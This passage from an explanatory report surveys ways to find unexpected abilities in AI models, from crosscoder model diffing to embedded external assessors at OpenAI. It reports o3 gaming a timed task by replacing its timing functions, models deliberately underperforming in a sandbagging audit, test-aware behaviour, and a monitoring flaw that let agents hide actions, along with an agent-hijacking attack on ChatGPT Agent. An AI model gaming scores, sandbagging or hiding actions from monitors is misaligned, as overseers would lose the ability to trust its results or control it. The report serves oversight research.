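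*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a related method for dangerous behaviours that people have already identified. The method extrapolates to rarer cases from the prompts in a small test that are most likely to produce the behaviour.

The Good-Turing estimate is the easiest method in this section to turn into a trigger because it gives a number without requiring anyone to name the missing ability. A rule could forbid release until the estimated chance of a new discovery fell below 1%. But a company could satisfy that rule with thousands of routine arithmetic questions, so an independent body would have to choose the probes. The rule also wouldn't account for how dangerous the missing abilities were, so it could block a model with many undiscovered talents for poetry and allow the release of one with a single rare, lethal skill.

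### Comparing a new model with an older one

Model diffing compares the internal activity of two AI models to find what only one of them has, much as programmers updating software usually review only the lines that changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, recommend the method for "unknown unknowns", because researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for.

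At any moment, a network's activity is a long list of numbers. A tool called a crosscoder learns to rebuild those lists for two models from a common set of features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. For each feature, researchers can calculate

share belonging to model A = (strength in A) / (strength in A + strength in B).

A share near 1 means that only model A uses the feature, and a share near 0.5 means that both models do. The researchers read the texts that most activate an unusual feature, then strengthen or weaken that feature to see how the model's answers change.

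An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss differences between two models because it is trained to reconstruct both at once, which favours features they share. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model alone. They first tested this on artificial data containing 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Their version recovered more of those 102 than older designs, usually with more false alarms. They consider that a good trade for a safety audit, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

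They then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, using models with about 8 billion parameters each. One feature unique to Qwen was associated with the views of the Chinese Communist Party, and adjusting it turned censorship on or off. Llama had a unique feature for American exceptionalism. A second comparison found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. The method found these features without anyone specifying them in advance, which is encouraging. But people already knew that Chinese models avoid certain political subjects, and there is not yet evidence that the method can find a difference nobody suspected.

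Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in a 2025 update to GPT-4o before users did, though nobody tested this. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that Anthropic did compare stages in the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that features related to tests became more active. The model didn't always mention that it recognised a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, so a search of its written reasoning would have missed some cases.

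Researchers can also compare models' behaviour, which doesn't require access to their internals. Lu and colleagues gave the 1,330 tasks invented for GPT-4o to a small Llama 3 model, and found that GPT-4o could do almost all the tasks the Llama model could. A company could give the same tasks to each new model and investigate every task that the previous model failed and the new one completed.

Comparing models' internals can also miss new abilities. Jiralerspong and Bricken used ordinary web pages and chat logs, so a feature that is active only while a model is breaking into a network might never have shown up. A new ability could also come from a better combination of features that both models already have.

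A rule could require a company to examine the features unique to a new model and explain them before release. The response would be decided once somebody understood what a feature did. The rule couldn't rely on the number of new features, because in this design the researchers choose how many to reserve for each model.

### Looking for something researchers have hidden

Researchers can test a search by hiding something in a model and seeing whether the search finds it, but nobody can calculate what share of real unknown abilities a search misses.

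*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several versions of model diffing on ten models, each of which had acquired an unusual behaviour through narrow extra training. A search counted as successful if it found a feature that demonstrably controlled the behaviour. The paper's own method succeeded on all ten models. One older method succeeded on six, and another succeeded on five with one setting and four with a second. The second older method appears to have succeeded only on models where the first did, so a team that ran all three older searches would still have missed four of the ten behaviours, the same number as if it had run only the best one.

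If a method finds ten hidden behaviours out of ten, we can be 95% confident only that it would find more than about 74% of behaviours of that kind. Behaviours produced by narrow extra training may also be easier to find than those that develop gradually alongside thousands of other changes.

Abilities are harder to find when a model hides them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a blue team had to work out which ones. The blue team did not win. The researchers later tried more methods, but by then they knew which models were underperforming, and they caution that success in these later tests is weak evidence that a method would have worked in the game. They could not estimate how often such a search fails because they had only ten models and one blue team. They also found that AI agents had severe limitations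 as auditors and that people were still better at detecting underperformance.

A regulator could still require a company's testers to find a certain share of abilities planted as a test before it accepted their report that a new model contained nothing unexpected. The regulator would have to keep planting new kinds that the testers hadn't practised on, but it wouldn't have to predict the next real ability.

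### Giving people time to explore

Skilled people can change their plan when something looks odd. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the examiners found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought the product's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting the flaws, but they later got past those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The full attack worked about half the time and would have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using. Examiners working through a checklist might have recorded both flaws as harmless.

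People can also notice that a good result is wrong. METR spent three weeks examining OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, METR found the model cheating in about 1–2% of its attempts. In one timed exercise, o3 replaced the functions that measured the time, so its program appeared extremely fast and its score alone would have suggested an excellent performance.

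Staged release can reveal rare behaviours because many more people use the model. A company gives the model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview after its internal review, and widens access if nothing alarming happens. If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 1% chance of encountering it, while a million uses will almost certainly produce several examples. The company must still notice them and be able to withdraw the model. Staged release also does not prevent damage that a model causes before anyone outside the company has access, as happened at Hugging Face.

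OpenAI began a more ambitious kind of examination in November 2026, after a pilot between 21 July and 11 August in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

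On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors". It hoped they would "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ considerably, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour that existing tests missed | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
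| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

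METR's task comes closest to an open search because, within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities, follow up what it finds and try new ways of bringing out hidden behaviour. Transluce could reveal gaps in the list of tests. Apollo begins with four specific claims, such as that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, so it is mostly checking for a danger that people have already named. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so a new ability in biology, for example, could go unnoticed unless an assessor happened to come across it.

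Much of the criticism concerns access. Altman had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks talking to employees is important because they "help you find your blind spots".

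Her objection is especially relevant to unlisted dangers, because an assessor who must request particular records has to know already which ones would be interesting. OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an outsider who could read internal discussions might have asked about the messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Before publishing information from employees, Apollo must either establish it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally, though it can report a refusal by OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at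 all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent when the company controls so much of what the assessors see.

Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The terms he quotes cover access and publication, and they let OpenAI decide what to do about a bad finding. An assessor's report could prompt a new threshold or embarrass the company into a pause, but neither would follow automatically. For a report to have automatic consequences, OpenAI would have to promise beforehand to pause a training run or delay a release until it had answered the assessors' most serious concerns, whatever those turned out to be.
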